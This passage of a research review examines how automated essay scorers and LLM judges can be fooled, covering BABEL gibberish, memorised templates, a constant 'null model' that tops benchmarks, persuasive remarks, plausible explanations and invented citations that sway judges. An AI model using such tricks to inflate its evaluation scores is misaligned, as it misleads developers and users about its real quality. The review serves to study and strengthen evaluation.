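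The last figure is weak evidence of agreement, because Lin and colleagues had marked 94% of the person's answers as true, and a judge that called everything true would have scored 94%. Depending on which answers GPT-judge got wrong, its kappa on this test was somewhere between −0.05 and 0.49. The results for language models are stronger evidence, since even the most truthful model they tested gave true answers only 58% of the time. But GPT-judge had trained on reference answers to the same questions, so none of these tests showed how it would do on new questions.

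Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) later tested judges on a much larger scale in *Reliability without Validity*, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 language models on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has pairs of answers for which experts gave a preference or called a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is the accepted choice.

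On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79 to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can explain only part of this gap. With three possible verdicts and a chance rate of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which they left out of raw agreement but apparently included in kappa.

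The results on JudgeBench matter more for truthfulness, because its labels depend on which answer is correct and not on taste. Only a capable judge can identify the correct answer, so the best judges did far better there than on MT-Bench, while weaker judges did worse. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa rose from 0.49 on MT-Bench to 0.88 on JudgeBench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.51 to 0.84. Llama 3.3 70B's kappa fell from 0.47 to 0.28, which moved it from fifth place to twentieth.

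MT-Bench scores did not show this difference in ability. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, scored 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench, but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places in the rankings between benchmarks, which is why Norman and colleagues recommend testing on more than one. Some of these changes mean little, because judges ranked next to each other on MT-Bench were less than a point apart on average. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the judges might do better in normal use.

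A judge could be highly consistent and still have low agreement. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for giving the same verdicts when asked again, the highest of the judges tested for this, but its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29.

### When the human marks are unreliable

Yeadon and colleagues tested how much agreement with human markers depends on the task by having five language models mark work from physics courses. The models ranked answers to 771 university exam questions much as human markers did, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.69, although they had no reference solutions. On 1,151 school and textbook questions, the correlations were 0.72 to 0.85 without a reference solution and 0.82 to 0.89 with one. Three of the models also marked 1,400 scientific plots, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.91. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers to the exam and textbook questions, so the correlations might be lower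 for students' answers.

Yeadon and colleagues tested models on scripts of five short essays. Five experienced markers had scored each script, and their rankings correlated at only 0.05 on average. No model did clearly better than chance at matching the markers' average ranking. The models also marked harshly, and their average mark differed from the human average by about 13 points out of 100. Showing the models five marked example scripts cut this error to 3.2, less than half the typical gap of 6.8 between two human markers, but did not improve their rankings.

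The average of five people's marks varies much less than one person's, so the smaller error is not a sign of better marking. By a rough calculation from the published figures, giving every script a mark of 66 would have produced an error of only about 2. The models had learned from the examples what marks people usually give.

Reference answers also affected how the models marked the physics questions. Without solutions, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero, typically wrong numbers with plausible units and notation. Correct solutions cut this to 2. But the number of answers that all five wrongly failed rose from 9 to 12, partly because the models required too close a match. For example, they rejected 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied deliberately false solutions, the average error was between 22 and 38%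 of the available marks, compared with between 7 and 11% with correct ones. Adding more truthfulness judges would not expose a wrong reference answer if they all rely on it.

Agreement studies are most useful for ruling a scorer out. If trained markers agree closely with one another but a machine does not agree with them, it is probably not ready to replace them. High agreement is harder to interpret, because very different methods can produce it. Perelman, who took his only programming class in 1967, was fairly confident that he could write a program to score the airship answers well by counting key words and phrases. On ordinary answers, his program might agree with the markers as often as one that assessed the explanation itself. The two programs would differ when a student listed the right words without explaining anything.

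## Experiments that tried to fool the scorer

Agreement studies mostly use texts whose writers weren't trying to exploit the machine. To find out what happens when writers do try, researchers have written essays and answers designed to mislead a scorer.

### Writers against e-rater

ETS ran an early test of this kind on its own scoring program, e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) recruited 27 writers, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. Each writer received two GRE questions and a description of how e-rater worked, including some of the words it looked for. For each question, they tried to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and one it would score too low. Two trained markers also scored the essays, without knowing what each writer had intended.

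| | Meant to score too high | Meant to score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 30 | 24 |
| E-rater erred in the intended direction | 26 | 10 |
| By half a point | 6 | 4 |
| By 1 or 1.5 points | 12 | 3 |
| By 2 points or more | 8 | 3 |

Writers found it much easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low. The most overrated essays repeated the same paragraphs several times. Others rambled or argued badly but used complex sentences and vocabulary that suited the topic. The National Council of Teachers of English wrote in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement against the technology, that some of the underrated essays had subtle transitions between ideas or many literary allusions.

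Across all 63 essays, including nine with no prediction, the two markers' scores correlated at 0.82, but e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37. On ordinary GRE essays, a later version of e-rater correlated with a human marker at 0.76 to 0.80. The writers were well-informed volunteers, so the experiment shows what could go wrong but not how often it did. Powers and colleagues reported in a 2014 summary of the study that ETS had since added flags for repeated text, which send an essay straight to a human marker.

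### The BABEL generator

Supporters of automated scoring replied to such demonstrations that expert writers could fool the programs but students could not. Perelman writes in *BABEL Generator* that he decided to test this claim with another computer program, since it would be less intelligent than any student. He built it in 2014 with three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard, meeting once a week for four weeks. The Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, takes up to three keywords and produces a meaningless essay of long, rare words in plausible sentence structures. One essay includes the question, "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?"

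In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Perelman reports that this gibberish received high scores from all four engines his team could use: e-rater, LightSide, a classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric, and EASE, which MIT developed for the online course provider edX. Pearson refused him access to its engine because he wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

His detailed results come from ETS's practice website for the GRE, where e-rater scored 38 BABEL essays. Sixteen got a 6, the top mark, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4. Longer essays tended to score higher, with 14 of the 21 essays of at least 950 words getting a 6, compared with two of the 17 shorter ones. The website's comments on top-scoring essays included "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue". E-rater did not score one further essay, but only because its 1,071 words exceeded the limit.

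No human marker read these essays. On the GRE, a person also scores each essay, and if that score differs greatly from e-rater's, a second person scores it. A candidate who wrote like BABEL would therefore have done badly. The experiment tested what e-rater's score measures, so the lack of a human marker was an advantage.

### A flag for nonsense, and Perelman's reply

ETS studied the problem on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), using 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 questions from five writing tasks in real examinations. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or a 5. None of its flags went off, including the one for repetition. The 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammar, lowered many scores to 3 on three of the tasks. On a task that asked for a comparison of two sources,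 the scores didn't change, and nearly all were 5s.

Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate BABEL essays from sincere ones that e-rater had scored similarly. The classifier used only the features that e-rater already computed for scoring, and it made no mistakes on 41,260 essays kept back for testing. The two groups barely overlapped on the measure of vocabulary sophistication in any of the five tasks.

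So e-rater's measurements were enough to detect the nonsense, but its scoring formula used them in the wrong way. The score is a weighted sum, in which rarer words keep raising the total however strange they become. The classifier treated the same extreme values as a sign that no student had written the essay.

A flag is useful only if it doesn't catch sincere writers, so Cahill and colleagues ran it on 434,656 essays by real candidates. It flagged 90 across five tasks, or about one essay in 4,800. They give 76 in their abstract, but that figure is for a single task. Human markers had given 89 of the 90 the lowest mark or declared them unscorable, and had given the other a 2, so the flag would have affected very few competent writers, if any.

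Perelman replied that the flag solved a nonexistent problem, because nobody can run the BABEL generator in an examination room. Cahill and colleagues had themselves written that students were unlikely to produce such incoherent text in a test. Perelman was worried about students who learn to pad their essays and memorise impressive words, and he thought the flag would almost certainly miss them.

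Neither side tested the flag on coached essays. The tiny number of flags could mean that few candidates use BABEL's methods, or that the flag misses moderate use of them. An earlier ETS experiment, which Cahill and colleagues describe, suggests that moderate use rarely raises a score. Researchers replaced up to 5% of an essay's words with longer and rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman replied that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words.

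His other objection is harder to answer. The flag stops an essay from receiving an e-rater score, but it doesn't change how e-rater scores writing, and the 2016 version would still have given the gibberish moderate to high marks. Cahill and colleagues recognised that blocking one trick at a time was not enough, and also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. It averaged between 0.092 and 0.096 for BABEL essays and between 0.103 and 0.135 for sincere ones. The two groups hardly overlapped on four tasks, but they overlapped considerably on the task about two sources, where a cut-off would have flagged sincere essays too.

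### Memorised templates in English tests

Candidates in English-proficiency tests use a more practical method than BABEL's. They memorise a template, a prepared essay with gaps for words from the question, and fill it in during the test. Test scores can affect a person's job, university place or right to live in a country. Websites and test-preparation companies promote templates widely.

*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pearson tried to detect essays built from templates in its own test. The program compares each essay with a list of known templates and with the question, then measures how much text matches neither, which it treats as the candidate's own. The researchers trained it on 213 essays and tested it on 106. It caught 32 of the 55 heavily templated essays in the test set and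 wrongly flagged none of the other 51. Because 51 is a small sample, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

People also find templates hard to spot. In a separate exercise with 4,000 essays, two readings agreed on whether an essay was templated 77% of the time (kappa 0.45). Markers tend to give the first essay that uses a template the benefit of the doubt, and they realise it was templated only after seeing nearly identical wording several times.

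After Pearson put its detector into use, the detection rate began to fall. Samant and colleagues checked recent essays and social media, and found that candidates had switched to new templates after hearing that the "algorithm had changed". Detections jumped after each update to the detector, then declined again. Pearson hasn't published the rates. The advice to candidates also improved, with online videos increasingly telling them that a template alone would not earn a high score, and that they should address the question and write correct English.

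### Persuading a judge

Language models can recognise gibberish, but some benchmarks that use them as judges have still been fooled. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same reply to every question. It achieved top-ranking results on three popular benchmarks, winning 86.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 (after a correction for length) and scoring 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

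Unlike e-rater, which has no instructions, a judge receives its instructions and the answer as one piece of text, so the answer can interfere with how the judge follows the instructions. The null model succeeded two years ago, and experiments since then have mostly tested subtler influences.

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested persuasive remarks on mathematics solutions, because persuasive wording should not affect whether a solution is correct. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, which people then checked. Fourteen language models scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without a persuasive remark. The remarks used seven techniques, such as claiming that an expert had approved the solution or that the judge had approved similar work before.

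The table shows the average change in score over the six benchmarks for three of the judges, calculated from the published results.

| Technique | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with past judgments | +4.9% | +4.0% | +1.7% |
| Expert approval | +4.6% | +0.9% | −1.0% |
| Appeal to the judge's role | +4.6% | +1.1% | about 0 |
| Effort that deserves a return | +2.6% | +2.6% | +1.6% |
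| Majority support | +0.6% | −0.4% | −4.5% |
| Flattery | +0.5% | +0.9% | −1.1% |
| Pity | −1.2% | −1.7% | −1.8% |

The largest rise in any single test was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average went from 3.88 to 4.19. Hwang and colleagues concluded that every judge was vulnerable, but they counted any rise as a success and excluded decreases from their averages. GPT-4o's scores rose in only 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and fell by 0.7% on average. Its scores fell on all six benchmarks when solutions claimed majority support.

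The scores without any persuasion are at least as worrying. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the faulty solutions between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them between 2.6 and 3.3. Some credit for sound steps may be fair, but the models were already lenient, and the persuasive remarks added little to that.

Combining two persuasion techniques had a larger effect than using one, and raised the scores Qwen 2.5 14B gave by up to 10.6%. Telling that judge to ignore persuasion helped against only some techniques. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because it included the persuasive claims in its reasoning.

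### Newer judges and plausible explanations

LLM judges have become harder to sway since GPT-3.5 Turbo, but irrelevant cues can still influence them. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports a susceptibility rate of 28.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo when the cue was an appeal to authority, compared with 10.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For claims about what the majority thinks, the rates were 43.6, 15.1 and 19.5, respectively. Even the two less susceptible models date from early 2025.

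Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same pairs of answers to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They then made changes that should not affect the verdict, such as adding a fake citation or a claim that most people preferred one answer. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when the same prompt was repeated from the share that changed after these edits. The 2026 judges hardly changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. They were also less biased than eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. Several decision models favored an answer when told that most people preferred it. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical decision model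 from 99% to 42%.

Accuracy here means choosing the better answer, so it doesn't show how often a false answer passes as true. In some pairs, both answers were correct and one was merely clearer. In the others, the "better" answer was the one an existing dataset listed as preferred.

Judging answers to questions about images comes closer to judging truth. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges a picture, a question about it and a right or wrong answer, sometimes with an explanation supporting the answer. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. An ordinary explanation, written with no instruction to persuade, cut this to 29.7%. Explanations that used deliberate persuasion techniques were no more effective, cutting it to 29.9%.

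The explanations also made judges reject fewer of the correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. To find out whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or merely more lenient, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates the two:

*d′* = z(*w*) − z(*r*)  and  *c* = ½ [z(*w*) + z(*r*)]

Here *w* is the share of wrong answers a judge rejects, *r* is the share of right answers it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means the judge separates right from wrong better, and a lower *c* means it accepts answers more readily. With the average rates above, an ordinary explanation raises *d′* only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers *c* from −0.46 to −0.84, which means the judges became more lenient.

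The effect on a benchmark could still be large. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are true. A judge with these average rates passes 69% of them without explanations (0.6 × 0.767 + 0.4 × 0.576) and 81% with explanations (0.6 × 0.874 + 0.4 × 0.703). The model's score rises 12 points without its answers becoming more truthful. The judge's accuracy also rises slightly, from 63% to 64%, so a developer who checked only that would see no problem.

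Seeing explanations affected the judges very differently. Open models' ability to reject wrong answers fell by about 20 points, and GPT-5.4's fell by 8. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a second set of questions. The main set had only 96 wrong answers, so small differences between judges mean little. Judging from an image may also be harder than judging a written fact, and the judges had no reference answer to check against.

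### What changes when the scorer can read

Repeated paragraphs and BABEL's gibberish fooled e-rater because it measured features of the text, not its meaning. The closest equivalents in Cai and colleagues' experiment had the opposite effect on language models. Generic explanations without specific content made the judges slightly stricter. Explanations taken from a different question made all 14 much stricter, raising their rejection rate for correct answers by 31 percentage points. Fluency alone no longer seems to be enough, though the null model shows that some irrelevant text can still win.

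Other tricks work only on a scorer that responds to meaning. A language model can treat a claim that an expert has checked the solution as evidence, while e-rater would only count the extra words. A plausible explanation is even more effective, because explanations often help a reader decide whether an answer is right. Templates fall somewhere in between, since they also deceive human markers until the markers have seen the same one a few times.

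Defenses against one trick have rarely worked against the next. ETS's flag for repetition missed every BABEL essay, and Pearson's list of templates went out of date as candidates found new ones. Defenses for machine judges have also had mixed results. Cai and colleagues tried telling judges to be cautious and having them solve the question first, but the benefit was limited and varied between models.

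A flag like the one for BABEL would be difficult to build for truthfulness judges. BABEL essays were easy to separate from sincere ones because no student writes that way, but a plausible explanation of a wrong answer can look just like an explanation of a right one. Looking for persuasive language wouldn't help. Across the 41 persuasion techniques Cai and colleagues tried, the strength of the rhetoric did not correlate with how far the judges' rejection of wrong answers fell. To catch a misleading explanation, a detector would have to check it against the image or the facts, which is what the judge was supposed to do.

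## Experiments that change one feature of a text

People trying to fool a scorer usually change several things at once. A BABEL essay is long, full of rare words and meaningless, so its high score doesn't show which features e-rater rewarded. To find out, researchers change one feature of a text, keep the rest as similar as they can, and check whether the score changes.

### Length in essays

Most of the evidence about length in essay scoring comes from comparing existing essays, not from experiments. Perelman estimated that length explains scores on 25-minute essays far better than on longer assignments, using reports from the College Board, an American testing organisation, and essays his own students had written. He also cites a study of untimed psychology essays in which length accounted for only 1.7% of the variation in grades. He attributes the strong link on 25-minute essays to unfamiliar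 topics as well as the short time limit.

The usual objection is that length also reflects fluency. A fluent writer can write more words in 25 minutes, and fluency is arguably part of what a writing test should measure. With more time, slower writers catch up, so length becomes a weaker sign of skill. This would also produce the pattern Perelman found, and his comparisons can't show whether the scores depended on length itself or on fluency.

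Word limits may explain some of the pattern too. As Perelman notes, longer assignments usually specify a length, so the essays vary less in length. Suppose length accounts for 49% of the variation in scores, and a word limit halves the spread of lengths. Length would then account for (0.49 × 0.25)/(0.49 × 0.25 + 0.51), or 19%, of the variation, even if markers rewarded each extra word as before.

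E-rater's development feature is an average passage length, so padding the passages raises it. A 280-word essay with seven labelled passages averages 40 words per passage, and adding 70 empty words to those passages raises the average to 50. According to Perelman, two ETS researchers found in 2008 that organization and development were so closely tied to length that a word count could replace both.

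### Neural scorers that react to the wrong changes

Neural essay scorers learn their own features, so nobody can work out from a formula how they will treat padding. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) describes tests that add lines from Wikipedia to an essay, related or unrelated to the question, and another that replaces the whole essay with one from BABEL. The researchers also asked people to score altered essays and showed them the scores of the originals. The people's scores differed significantly from the machines'.

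The researchers call a scorer *overstable* if it fails to distinguish altered essays from natural ones. This is the opposite of the best-known weakness of neural networks, in which a change too small for a person to notice produces a different output. Here the changes were obvious to people, but the scores changed too little.

*Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) found both weaknesses in neural scorers. It estimated how much each part of an essay contributed to the score, and found that a few words determined the score regardless of context. The scorers had also learned biases from their training essays that made them *oversensitive*, meaning that a small change in content could change the score a lot.

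A scorer that relies on a few words can miss changes that matter and respond to changes that don't. Suppose a scorer depends heavily on the words "economy" and "consequently". Shuffling an essay's sentences hardly changes its score, because both words are still there, even though the argument no longer makes sense. Replacing "consequently" with "so" lowers the score even though the argument is the same. A researcher who tried only one of these changes would miss one of the problems.

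The 2021 researchers could also detect altered essays, because the contributions of individual words followed unusual patterns. ETS's flag for BABEL essays relied on a similar idea.

### Length in judges

Studies from 2023 reported that language models used as judges had a marked preference for long answers. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost none. They compared the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the judge's choice, and the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

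Two other studies from the same year seem to disagree. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had people and language models rate how verbose 25 other models were. The model judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and the people's at 0.44. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that model judges rated passages as less relevant to a search query after another model had shortened them.

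These results are compatible partly because the judges had different tasks. Contreras asked judges to rate verbosity, which he defined by unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers of help. Longer answers have more room for these, so accurate verbosity ratings should rise with word count. When the same judges rated responsiveness, or how well an answer adapts to the user and engages with the request, their ratings correlated with length and formatting at 0.16 or less.

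The gap between 0.87 and 0.44 is also weaker evidence about the judges than it appears, because most of it could come from noise in the human ratings. The people's ratings of verbosity had an estimated reliability of 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Noise weakens correlations, and the standard correction is to divide by the square root of the reliability. This gives 0.44/√0.31, or 0.79, which is close to the judges' figure.

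Yu and colleagues tested four small open models, which labelled passages from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write shorter and longer versions of each passage, and kept only those that it classified as having the same meaning. Shortening consistently lowered the labels, while lengthening raised many low labels but sometimes lowered high ones.

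The way the researchers chose passages may explain part of the effect of lengthening. They sampled passages by the label each model had originally given, and a label of 0 can only go up, while a 3 can only go down. This doesn't explain why shortening lowered labels so consistently, but some of the lower labels may have been correct, because a summary can keep a passage's main point and lose a detail that a searcher needs.

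*Judging the Judges* (2026) separated padding from completeness. In some pairs of answers, the longer one contained filler, while in others it was more complete because the shorter one had been truncated. The table shows how five judges treated the filler. Positive numbers mean the judge preferred the longer answer.

| Judge | Preference when the longer answer was padded |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama | +0.24 to +0.44 |
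| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Claude | −0.12 |

When the longer answer was the complete one, all five models chose it 88 to 100% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o therefore rewarded completeness but not filler, while the other three rewarded both.

The correlations with length that Norman and colleagues report are surprisingly low, because even a good judge's choices should correlate with length to some extent. Chen and colleagues predicted 67.4% of people's votes on MT-Bench using only surface features such as length. The judges agreed with people's votes about 80% of the time, so their choices should have followed length a little as well. Even for a judge that ignored length, chance would typically move the correlation 0.01 to 0.02 away from zero, but 17 of the 21 figures were below 0.005.

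One possible explanation is that the judges saw each pair in both orders. A judge that always picks the longer answer would pick the first answer in one order and the second in the other. If the calculation recorded the same difference in length both times, the two choices would cancel out and the correlation would be zero. Norman and colleagues warn that their result comes from a single prompt and may not apply to others.

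Padding also seems to matter much less than errors. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had judges score single answers from 1 to 10. Making answers wordier lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 8.78, but adding a factual error lowered it to 4.00. Errors also lowered GPT-5.1's average from 9.20 to 3.38. However, the researchers started with the 50 answers that GPT-4o scored highest, which left little room for padding to raise a score.

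### Informative answers that are wrong

A longer answer often contains more information, and a judge may be responding to the information instead of the length. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied this in judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the name isn't visible, and the other invents a name and claims that it is written on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the picture didn't show the name.

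Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image or considering whether the answers were accurate. They then compared the judges' accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer and when people preferred the less informative one. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.0 percentage points lower in the second case, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 40.6 points lower. After the researchers made the answers equally long, the gaps were still 44.6 and 33.7 points.

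GPT-4o's overall accuracy on this benchmark was 66%, but it did much worse on the harder cases. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs. The published figures imply that GPT-4o was right about 85% of the time in those pairs and about 26% of the time in the rest, which is below chance. A program that always picked the more informative answer would have scored 68%, more than any of the six judges tested. Hiding the image from the judges lowered their accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

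The researchers sorted existing pairs instead of editing them, so the pairs with misleading detail may have been harder in other ways. Common judging prompts ask for depth and detail as well as accuracy, so a judge can favour an informative answer partly because it was instructed to. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in TruthfulQA by using one judge for truth and another for informativeness.

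Zou and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge first correct both answers against the image and then compare the originals with the corrected version. This improved accuracy by up to 9.8%. The judges they tested are now old, but the same problem could affect any judge that gives a single verdict on both accuracy and helpfulness.

### Hedged answers

Models are usually more useful when they admit uncertainty, so a judge that penalises hedging could discourage honesty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a test called EMBER to measure whether judges do this. The researchers had GPT-4o add phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content, and people checked the results. The judges were then given a reference answer and marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

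The table shows how often five judges agreed with people about GPT-4's answers, 844 of which were correct and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Correct answers, plain | Correct answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
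| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Hedging made most of the judges more likely to reject both right and wrong answers. GPT-4 had answered 84% of the questions correctly. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, its score would have been 88% for the plain answers and 42% for the hedged ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the scores would have been 81% and 64%. When people marked 100 of the answers, their marking was 87.3% accurate for the plain versions and 87.0% accurate for the hedged ones.

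A reference answer probably limited the effect of hedging. Hedging hardly changed Llama 3 70B's judgments in the table, but the researchers also had it compare GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to open-ended instructions. It preferred GPT-4o's responses 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to them.

These results come from 2024 models, and newer judges do much better when the question has a factual answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models 500 pairs of answers to TruthfulQA questions. In each pair, the true answer used uncertain language and the false one sounded certain. In a separate test, the true answer was plain and the false one cited an invented study or institution. The table shows how often each judge chose the true answer.

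| Judge | Hedged truth against confident falsehood | Plain truth against invented citation | Invented citation, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

A confident tone rarely misled these judges, but citations often did. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so the models may have learned its answers in training, which would make it easier to judge an answer correctly despite its hedging. That possibility makes the effect of citations more worrying, because they misled models that probably had the information to reject the false answers.

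The warning told judges, before they decided, that citations might bias them. Yin and colleagues also had judges review their own verdicts afterwards. Of the 106 mistakes Claude Opus 4.6 had made in the citation test, this review corrected 28, while the warning corrected 62. In its reviews, the model typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

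Hedging still affects models' judgments when no fact settles the question. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in a more confident or a less confident style. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed them. The models consistently favoured the more confident versions, although the rewrites were meant to preserve the scientific content.

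However, the cautious rewrites changed the amount of hedging far more than the confident ones did. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6. Much of the difference in scores could therefore be a penalty for excessive hedging, which might also irritate human reviewers. Cautious wording can also change a paper's meaning, because writing that data "may suggest" a result is a weaker claim than reporting the result.

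Newer models haven't become steadier in every respect. Across twelve tests with edits that shouldn't have affected the verdict, Lukassen and colleagues counted how many verdicts changed beyond the number expected by chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 14.0 verdicts per 100, GPT-4o changed 8.7, and the median judge from 2026 changed 9.7.

### Changes that should alter the verdict

Most experiments on judges make a change that shouldn't matter and check that the verdict stays the same. A good judge must also change its verdict when the change does matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues define a measure for each:

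S = the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged

R = the share of verdicts that change after an edit that changes the correct verdict

They call S *invariance* and R *sensitivity*. An overstable essay scorer has low sensitivity, and an oversensitive one has low invariance.

Invariance is measured on edits that shouldn't change the verdict and sensitivity on edits that should, so a judge can have any combination of the two. A judge that approves every text has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both judges are useless, yet each averages 0.5 across the two measures. A developer who makes a judge steadier can't assume that it has also become better at detecting real changes.

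Whether an edit should change the score depends on what the judge is assessing. Adding "I'm not sure" to a correct answer doesn't make it false, so EMBER treated hedging as irrelevant. But if the judge is assessing whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, removing a hedge can make an acceptable claim too strong.

Chen and colleagues asked the second question about scientific claims. They made some edits that overstated the *scope* or *strength* of a finding, and other, harmless edits to style, word order and formatting. For example, if a study found that a drug may lower blood pressure in older patients, writing that it may do so in all patients overstates the scope, and writing that it definitely does so in older patients overstates the strength.

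Three people independently decided whether each of 478 edits made a sentence claim more than the evidence supported. The researchers kept 246 edits that did and 96 that didn't. They had seven language models grade the sentences, and set each model's threshold for changing a verdict so that its invariance was at least 0.90. This prevents a judge from appearing sensitive because it reacts to every edit.

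Average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. The table shows the results for each kind of edit.

| Edit | Type | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Removing the conditions of the finding | Strength | 37.9% |
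| Presenting one observation as a general property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reordering clauses | Harmless | 8.4% |
| Changing the level of formality | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Changing the format | Harmless | 2.9% |

On average, the judges noticed 38.3% of the edits to scope and 26.2% of those to strength. All seven noticed a larger share of the scope edits, although for one judge the difference was only 0.3 points. The two types overlap, since the judges noticed when a condition was missing more often than when the population was widened. Chen and colleagues also found that a different way of grouping the edits explained the results slightly better. They say in their abstract that asking a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite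 ways, but they didn't measure this.

The results for hedges show why both measures are necessary. In EMBER, adding a hedge to GPT-4's correct answers changed 19.8% of GPT-4o's verdicts, which was far too many because the answers were still correct. Removing a hedge in the later study changed a similar share of verdicts, 21.0%, but that was far too few because the claims now went beyond the evidence.

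The average of 0.319 shouldn't be taken as a general figure for language models. The seven judges were mostly small or inexpensive, and their sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A judge can also detect a change and still give the same verdict if its scale is too coarse to show the difference.

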